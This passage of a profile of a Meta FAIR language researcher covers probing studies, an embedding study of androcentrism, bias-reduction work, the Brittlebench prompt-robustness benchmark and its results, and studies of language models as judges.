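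They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It provided more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent. Few words are ambiguous between parts of speech, so knowing the word is usually enough to tell which part of speech it is.

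Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) published the main reply within months, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They started from the same equation and showed that Hewitt and Liang's worry was valid. A low error can mean that the states are rich in information or that the probe has learned the task well, and a researcher cannot tell which from the error alone. They recommended always using a control. Their finding does not refute the argument about measurement, because a probe that has learned the task well gives a more accurate estimate of the information. It matters more to someone who wants to credit the language model with organising that information usefully.

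Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that Hewitt and Liang's control was nearly equivalent to the one Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, which replaces the states with something less informative. Their mathematics supports this better than their experiments, in which the two criteria correlated at only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. They counted this as agreement because accuracy and error, two ways of scoring the same control, correlated no better.

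Later that year Williams and Cotterell helped to revise the original position. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that choosing probes for performance alone reveals nothing about the model. Choosing them for simplicity alone was no better, because it ranked a code that merely identifies each word above BERT. They recommended using harder tasks and reporting the best accuracy a probe can reach at each level of complexity. When probes had to predict the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT had a large advantage over embeddings that ignore context.

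Any probe can detect information in a model's states that the model doesn't use, a further limitation that Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the states and see whether the output changes.

### "People = men"

The work on grammatical gender also led to a project in social psychology. Williams told Potts and Alic that April Bailey and Andrei Cimpian of NYU were discussing the work with her when they asked whether NLP tools could measure androcentrism, the tendency to treat men as the typical example of a person.

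In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022), Bailey, Williams and Cimpian used fastText embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of mostly English web text. To measure how similarly two words are used, they took the cosine of the angle between the words' embeddings, which is 1 for identical use and around 0 for unrelated use. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

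They compiled 30 words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", 38 for women and 36 for men. Six raters who did not know the hypothesis checked how well the words on the initial lists fitted each concept. The researchers then calculated the average similarity of each word for people to the words for women and to the words for men.

The words for people were closer to the words for men by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions. An earlier study of embeddings had found a much larger difference, 1.24, for the association of science with men and the arts with women. Words for what people are like and what they do were also closer to the words for men, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations.

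Bailey and colleagues also predicted an asymmetry in stereotypes. If "person" largely means "man", words for men should go with every kind of trait, and words for women mainly with stereotypically female ones. As predicted, words for women were closer to traits like "compassionate" than to traits like "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. The difference for words for women alone was only just significant, but the same comparison with verbs gave a much clearer result.

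The main result did not depend on any single word, and remained when the researchers removed words such as "he" that can refer to a person of unknown gender. Words for men were not significantly more frequent in the text, so frequency does not explain the bias. The researchers also found the bias in embeddings trained on biomedical writing.

The researchers preregistered three replications using GloVe, another method of making embeddings. Preregistering means recording the planned analysis before carrying it out, which makes it harder to p-hack, or try one analysis after another until something is significant. The GloVe embeddings also came from web text, so the replications mainly show that the result does not depend on fastText.

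Williams told Potts and Alic that she was "a big fan" of preregistration, which is common in psychology but rare in NLP. She said that readers of an NLP paper often cannot tell how its authors chose their settings, and that the field had not begun to deal with p-hacking. Potts suggested that public leaderboards have a similar effect to preregistration, since researchers cannot withdraw a bad score. Williams thought the comparison was reasonable when the test answers are secret. She was less sure how preregistration would work for inventing a new kind of model or measuring social bias, where researchers have not agreed on what to measure.

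Bailey and colleagues describe their finding as a bias in "our species' collective view of itself". That goes too far for a corpus mostly in English, and they acknowledge that features of English may contribute to the result. Their word lists also leave out nonbinary people. Another limit is that fastText gives each word one embedding that blends all its senses, such as "man" the noun and "man" the verb. Newer models give a word different embeddings in different sentences. Williams said they chose the older embeddings mostly for practical reasons, because her co-authors found them easier to understand, and that they were considering newer ones. She was also working on a way to rewrite training text so that it associates fewer things with one gender.

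## Present role at Meta FAIR and public views on AI

Williams still works at FAIR, eight years after joining. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much language models' scores depend on wording, lists her affiliation as FAIR and includes her as one of two contact authors. The paper is dated 23 October 2026.

FAIR's leadership and structure have changed during Williams's time there. Joelle Pineau, her co-author on the scrambled-sentence study, had directed the division since 2023 and announced in April 2025 that she was stepping down, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that Meta made FAIR part of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, that year and cut about 600 AI jobs in October, some of them at FAIR. *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) identifies the computer scientist Dawn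 Song as Meta's new vice president for AI research.

### Measuring and reducing bias

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, which Williams published with Rebecca Qian and four others later in 2022, describes the method for rewriting training text that she had mentioned that April. A perturbation is a controlled change to a text, such as replacing "mother" with "father" or "parent". Swapping words from a list works badly, because "her" sometimes has to become "his" and sometimes "him", and should change only where it refers to the right person. The team therefore had people rewrite about 98,000 passages, changing the gender, ethnicity or age of somebody mentioned, and trained a model to do the same. Language models trained on the rewritten text usually did better on tests of bias and no worse on ordinary language tasks.

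Williams had already pointed out a limit of the method when she spoke to Potts and Alic. Swapping words, such as "mother" for "father", does not change which topics the text covers, because those depend on who wrote it. If a group of people writes little of what is on the web, the subjects they would have written about stay rare. She also thought the field should do something about the bias, and disagreed with researchers who think a model should simply reflect the world as it is.

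Williams really wanted to generate all the training text artificially. Model builders would then know exactly what was in their data, be accountable for it, and be able to decide how often each association should occur. She had no idea how to make this work and said it might be futile. Artificial training text is now commonly used to build language models. Meta's advertisement for a job at FAIR, *AI Research Scientist, Text Data Research*, lists generating it among the team's tasks, though the stated purpose is to overcome a shortage of data. Fairness is a harder goal because somebody still has to decide what a fair distribution of associations would be.

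In 2022, most tests for bias covered only a few groups. Eric Smith, Williams and three colleagues built a broader one, HolisticBias, with help from people its terms describe. It has nearly 600 descriptors on 13 demographic axes, such as age, disability and religion. Combined with nouns and sentence templates, these produce over 450,000 prompts. The team used the prompts to find biases that earlier tests had missed, both in language models and in a classifier meant to detect offensive text. The paper's title, *"I'm sorry to hear that"*, refers to the sympathy that a chatbot offered when people mentioned certain identities. Such differences are easy to count, but whether the sympathy is insulting or kind depends on the case.

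Her safety work with MLCommons concerned AILuminate, a benchmark that assesses language models' responses in 12 hazard categories. She announced the AILuminate paper on Bluesky in March 2025.

### Brittlebench

In the 2021 scrambled-sentence experiments, models often gave the same answer despite large changes in word order. Brittlebench is about the opposite fault, in which a model changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Williams and four colleagues had found an example in 2024, when reordering the answer options lowered models' scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge.

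Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in existing benchmarks in four ways:

- They changed individual words, by adding typos or extra spaces, dropping small words such as "of", splitting words in two or running them together.
- They padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, normally five at each end.
- They added material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- They had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, paraphrase the question.

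They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The prompts contained no worked examples. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the original questions, then the percentage points it lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Changed words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
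|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

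Changes to words hurt every model by a similar amount, regardless of the model's size. By default, each word had a 50 percent chance of getting a typo, a much higher rate than in most people's typing. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its wording, so people's own rephrasings might do more harm.

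The largest drop, "~21%" in the abstract, was for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. It lost 21.6 points, half its original score, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Part of this loss is probably a formatting failure, because the scoring program accepted only answers inside a particular tag. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding reduced the model's score from 33.1 to 10.7 percent, well below what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options. Omitting the tag is a real fault, but a less interesting one than failing to follow the question.

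Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save computing power, and they describe the results as a lower bound on how well it handles altered prompts. On the original questions it scored below the smallest Qwen model, so the table is a poor guide to how well GPT-5 could perform with full reasoning.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording

An average score does not reveal whether a model reliably knows some answers and not others, or gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in the next. Romanou and colleagues separate these with a standard result about variance. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the wording. Then

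Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)].

The first term measures how much the model's average accuracy varies from question to question, which reflects the questions' difficulty. The second measures how much its answers to a single question vary with the wording, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each. It gets the first right all four times and the second right twice. Six of the eight answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item part is the variance between the two questions' accuracies, 1 and 0.5, which is 0.0625. The prompt part is the average variance within each question. That variance is 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so the prompt part is 0.125. Brittleness is the prompt part as a share of the total, here two thirds.

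The share was about half for most of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, and lower for the two commercial models, though still above a quarter. These figures are upper bounds because each model answered each version of a question only once, so any randomness in its answers to the same prompt counts as sensitivity to wording.

The score is also useful only alongside accuracy, because a high share is not necessarily a bad sign. A model that gets every question right in nine wordings out of ten is 90 percent accurate, even though all of its variance comes from the wording. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has a brittleness of zero but is only 50 percent accurate.

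The same problem affects comparisons of benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once most models know the material, they differ in how well they handle untidy prompts. But guessing would produce much the same result, because a model that guesses also gets a question right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the smaller models, guessing is at least as likely an explanation on questions as hard as GPQA's.

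### Rankings and reasoning

A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Several of those models had similar scores to begin with, and swapping two neighbours counts as a change, so the correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure of the size of the effect. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples, putting spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, but padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings considerably, with correlations of only 0.63 to 0.67.

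All this assumes that the altered questions still have the same answers. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of them, from the four kinds of change most likely to cause trouble, and found only five that had lost necessary information. In one kind of failure, splitting the words in "greater than" damaged a question's logic. Three experts who checked a smaller sample agreed with one another 89 percent of the time. They would have agreed almost every time if they had all found problems as rarely as GPT-5 did, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that had really become harder to understand.

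Letting a model reason before it answers helped less than one might expect. With Claude Opus 4.5, written reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the average loss from altered words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In a programming test, models copied the faults in the prompt into their code. One wrote "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but does not run.

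Romanou and colleagues conclude that larger and better-trained models still have the problem. Their evidence supports this for changed words, but the effect of padding varied widely between models and was small for the two commercial ones. Those two were about a year old by October 2026, and stronger models had replaced them. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its method, since anyone can apply the same alterations to a new model before trusting a lead of a point or two.

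### Models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people to train other models. A model may act as a judge that chooses the better of two answers, or as a debater whose arguments help a person supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, including Williams, tested whether models can fill these roles when people disagree. They collected questions with two defensible positions and no consensus. The models could give balanced open-ended answers, but tended to take a side when acting as judges or debaters.

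A new model trained on such a judge's choices may learn one side of a dispute as the correct answer, even if no person chose that side. If the judge gives balanced answers in ordinary conversation, the developer would have no warning of this. The finding concerns questions without a consensus, so it does not rule out using models to judge proofs or computer programs.

Three years earlier, Williams had co-written a broader objection, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), with Zeerak Talat, Ryan Cotterell and three others. They criticised the approach to automating morality used in Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Delphi had learned from crowdworkers' judgements to give a moral judgement of a situation described to it. They argued that research on machine ethics should concentrate on technology that is in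 use now or soon will be, and should be transparent, democratic and clear about who is accountable.

Liwei Jiang and Delphi's other builders defended the project that year in a revised version of their paper. They said that Delphi described people's judgements and did not prescribe what was right, and they acknowledged that it was biased and inconsistent. But they argued that AI systems were already making decisions with moral consequences, and that models without such training were much worse at telling good conduct from bad.

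That is a good reason to teach AI systems about moral norms, but a weaker one for building a model that gives a verdict on anything a user types. A person who reads "it's wrong" probably won't take it as a report on what some crowdworkers thought. Limiting AI to specific uses, as the critics prefer, would make responsibility easier to assign, but it helps less with general-purpose assistants, which people now consult about almost everything.

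### Her own views

Williams spoke most fully about AI in general in the April 2022 interview, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Potts asked whether anything about the brain would permanently prevent neural networks from matching what it can do. She said she did not know, but she bet that the methods of the time would not reach full human-like general intelligence. "Maybe I'm just a skeptic," she added. She worried that people stretch terms such as "human-like" when it suits them, and that nobody had settled what a model would have to do to qualify as human-like.

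Her main reason was that people speak because they want to convey something, whereas a model had no real goal and only produced what it predicted was likely. She thought models would not come very close to people without something like consciousness or conscious goals, though she admitted that nobody understands consciousness in people either. She did not think a machine had to copy the brain's chemistry or have a robot arm to learn language. She was most interested in abstract concepts, such as the several meanings of "and".

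Systems built on language models now complete long programming jobs and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Developers also train them to accomplish tasks as well as to predict text, so her description of models without goals no longer fits how they behave. Their achievements are little evidence of whether they have conscious goals. Her bet is hard to settle, both for the reason she gave and because it concerned the methods of 2022, which developers have since changed considerably.

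She also thought in 2022 that language models had become interesting to linguists. Their success challenged some assumptions about how people acquire language, particularly those held by followers of Noam Chomsky. But models learn from far more words than any child hears, and children also learn by touching things and interacting with people. She had not yet seen a convincing attempt to train a model the way a baby learns. The BabyLM challenge addresses the difference in quantity by limiting training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears before the mid-teens. In 2023, the best entries outscored some models trained on vastly more text.

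Her later public comments are narrower, and are about the AI systems of 2025 rather than future ones. In April of that year, people noticed that if they typed an invented phrase followed by "meaning" into Google, its AI would explain the phrase as a well-known idiom. Williams wrote on Bluesky that this showed how language models "match form over fact". She suggested that the word "meaning" presupposes that there is an idiom to explain, and that the system accepts this, though she noted that the usual linguistic tests for presupposition were hard to apply in this case. In June she recommended IntPhys 2, a benchmark that tests whether models understand the physics of events in videos, because it was very hard for models but not for people.

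Williams has said more about Meta's debate over releasing large models than about her own position. She told Potts and Alic that she had had "many, many conversations" at Meta about how to make sure a model is safe from the beginning, be open about those efforts and encourage outsiders to audit it. The discussions could become heated. In July 2023 she and 67 co-authors published the paper on Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta let others download, but being one of so many contributors is little evidence of her own opinion of the release. Two years later, advertising a position on her team for a researcher to study the inner workings of models, she said the ideal candidate would be "excited about open science".
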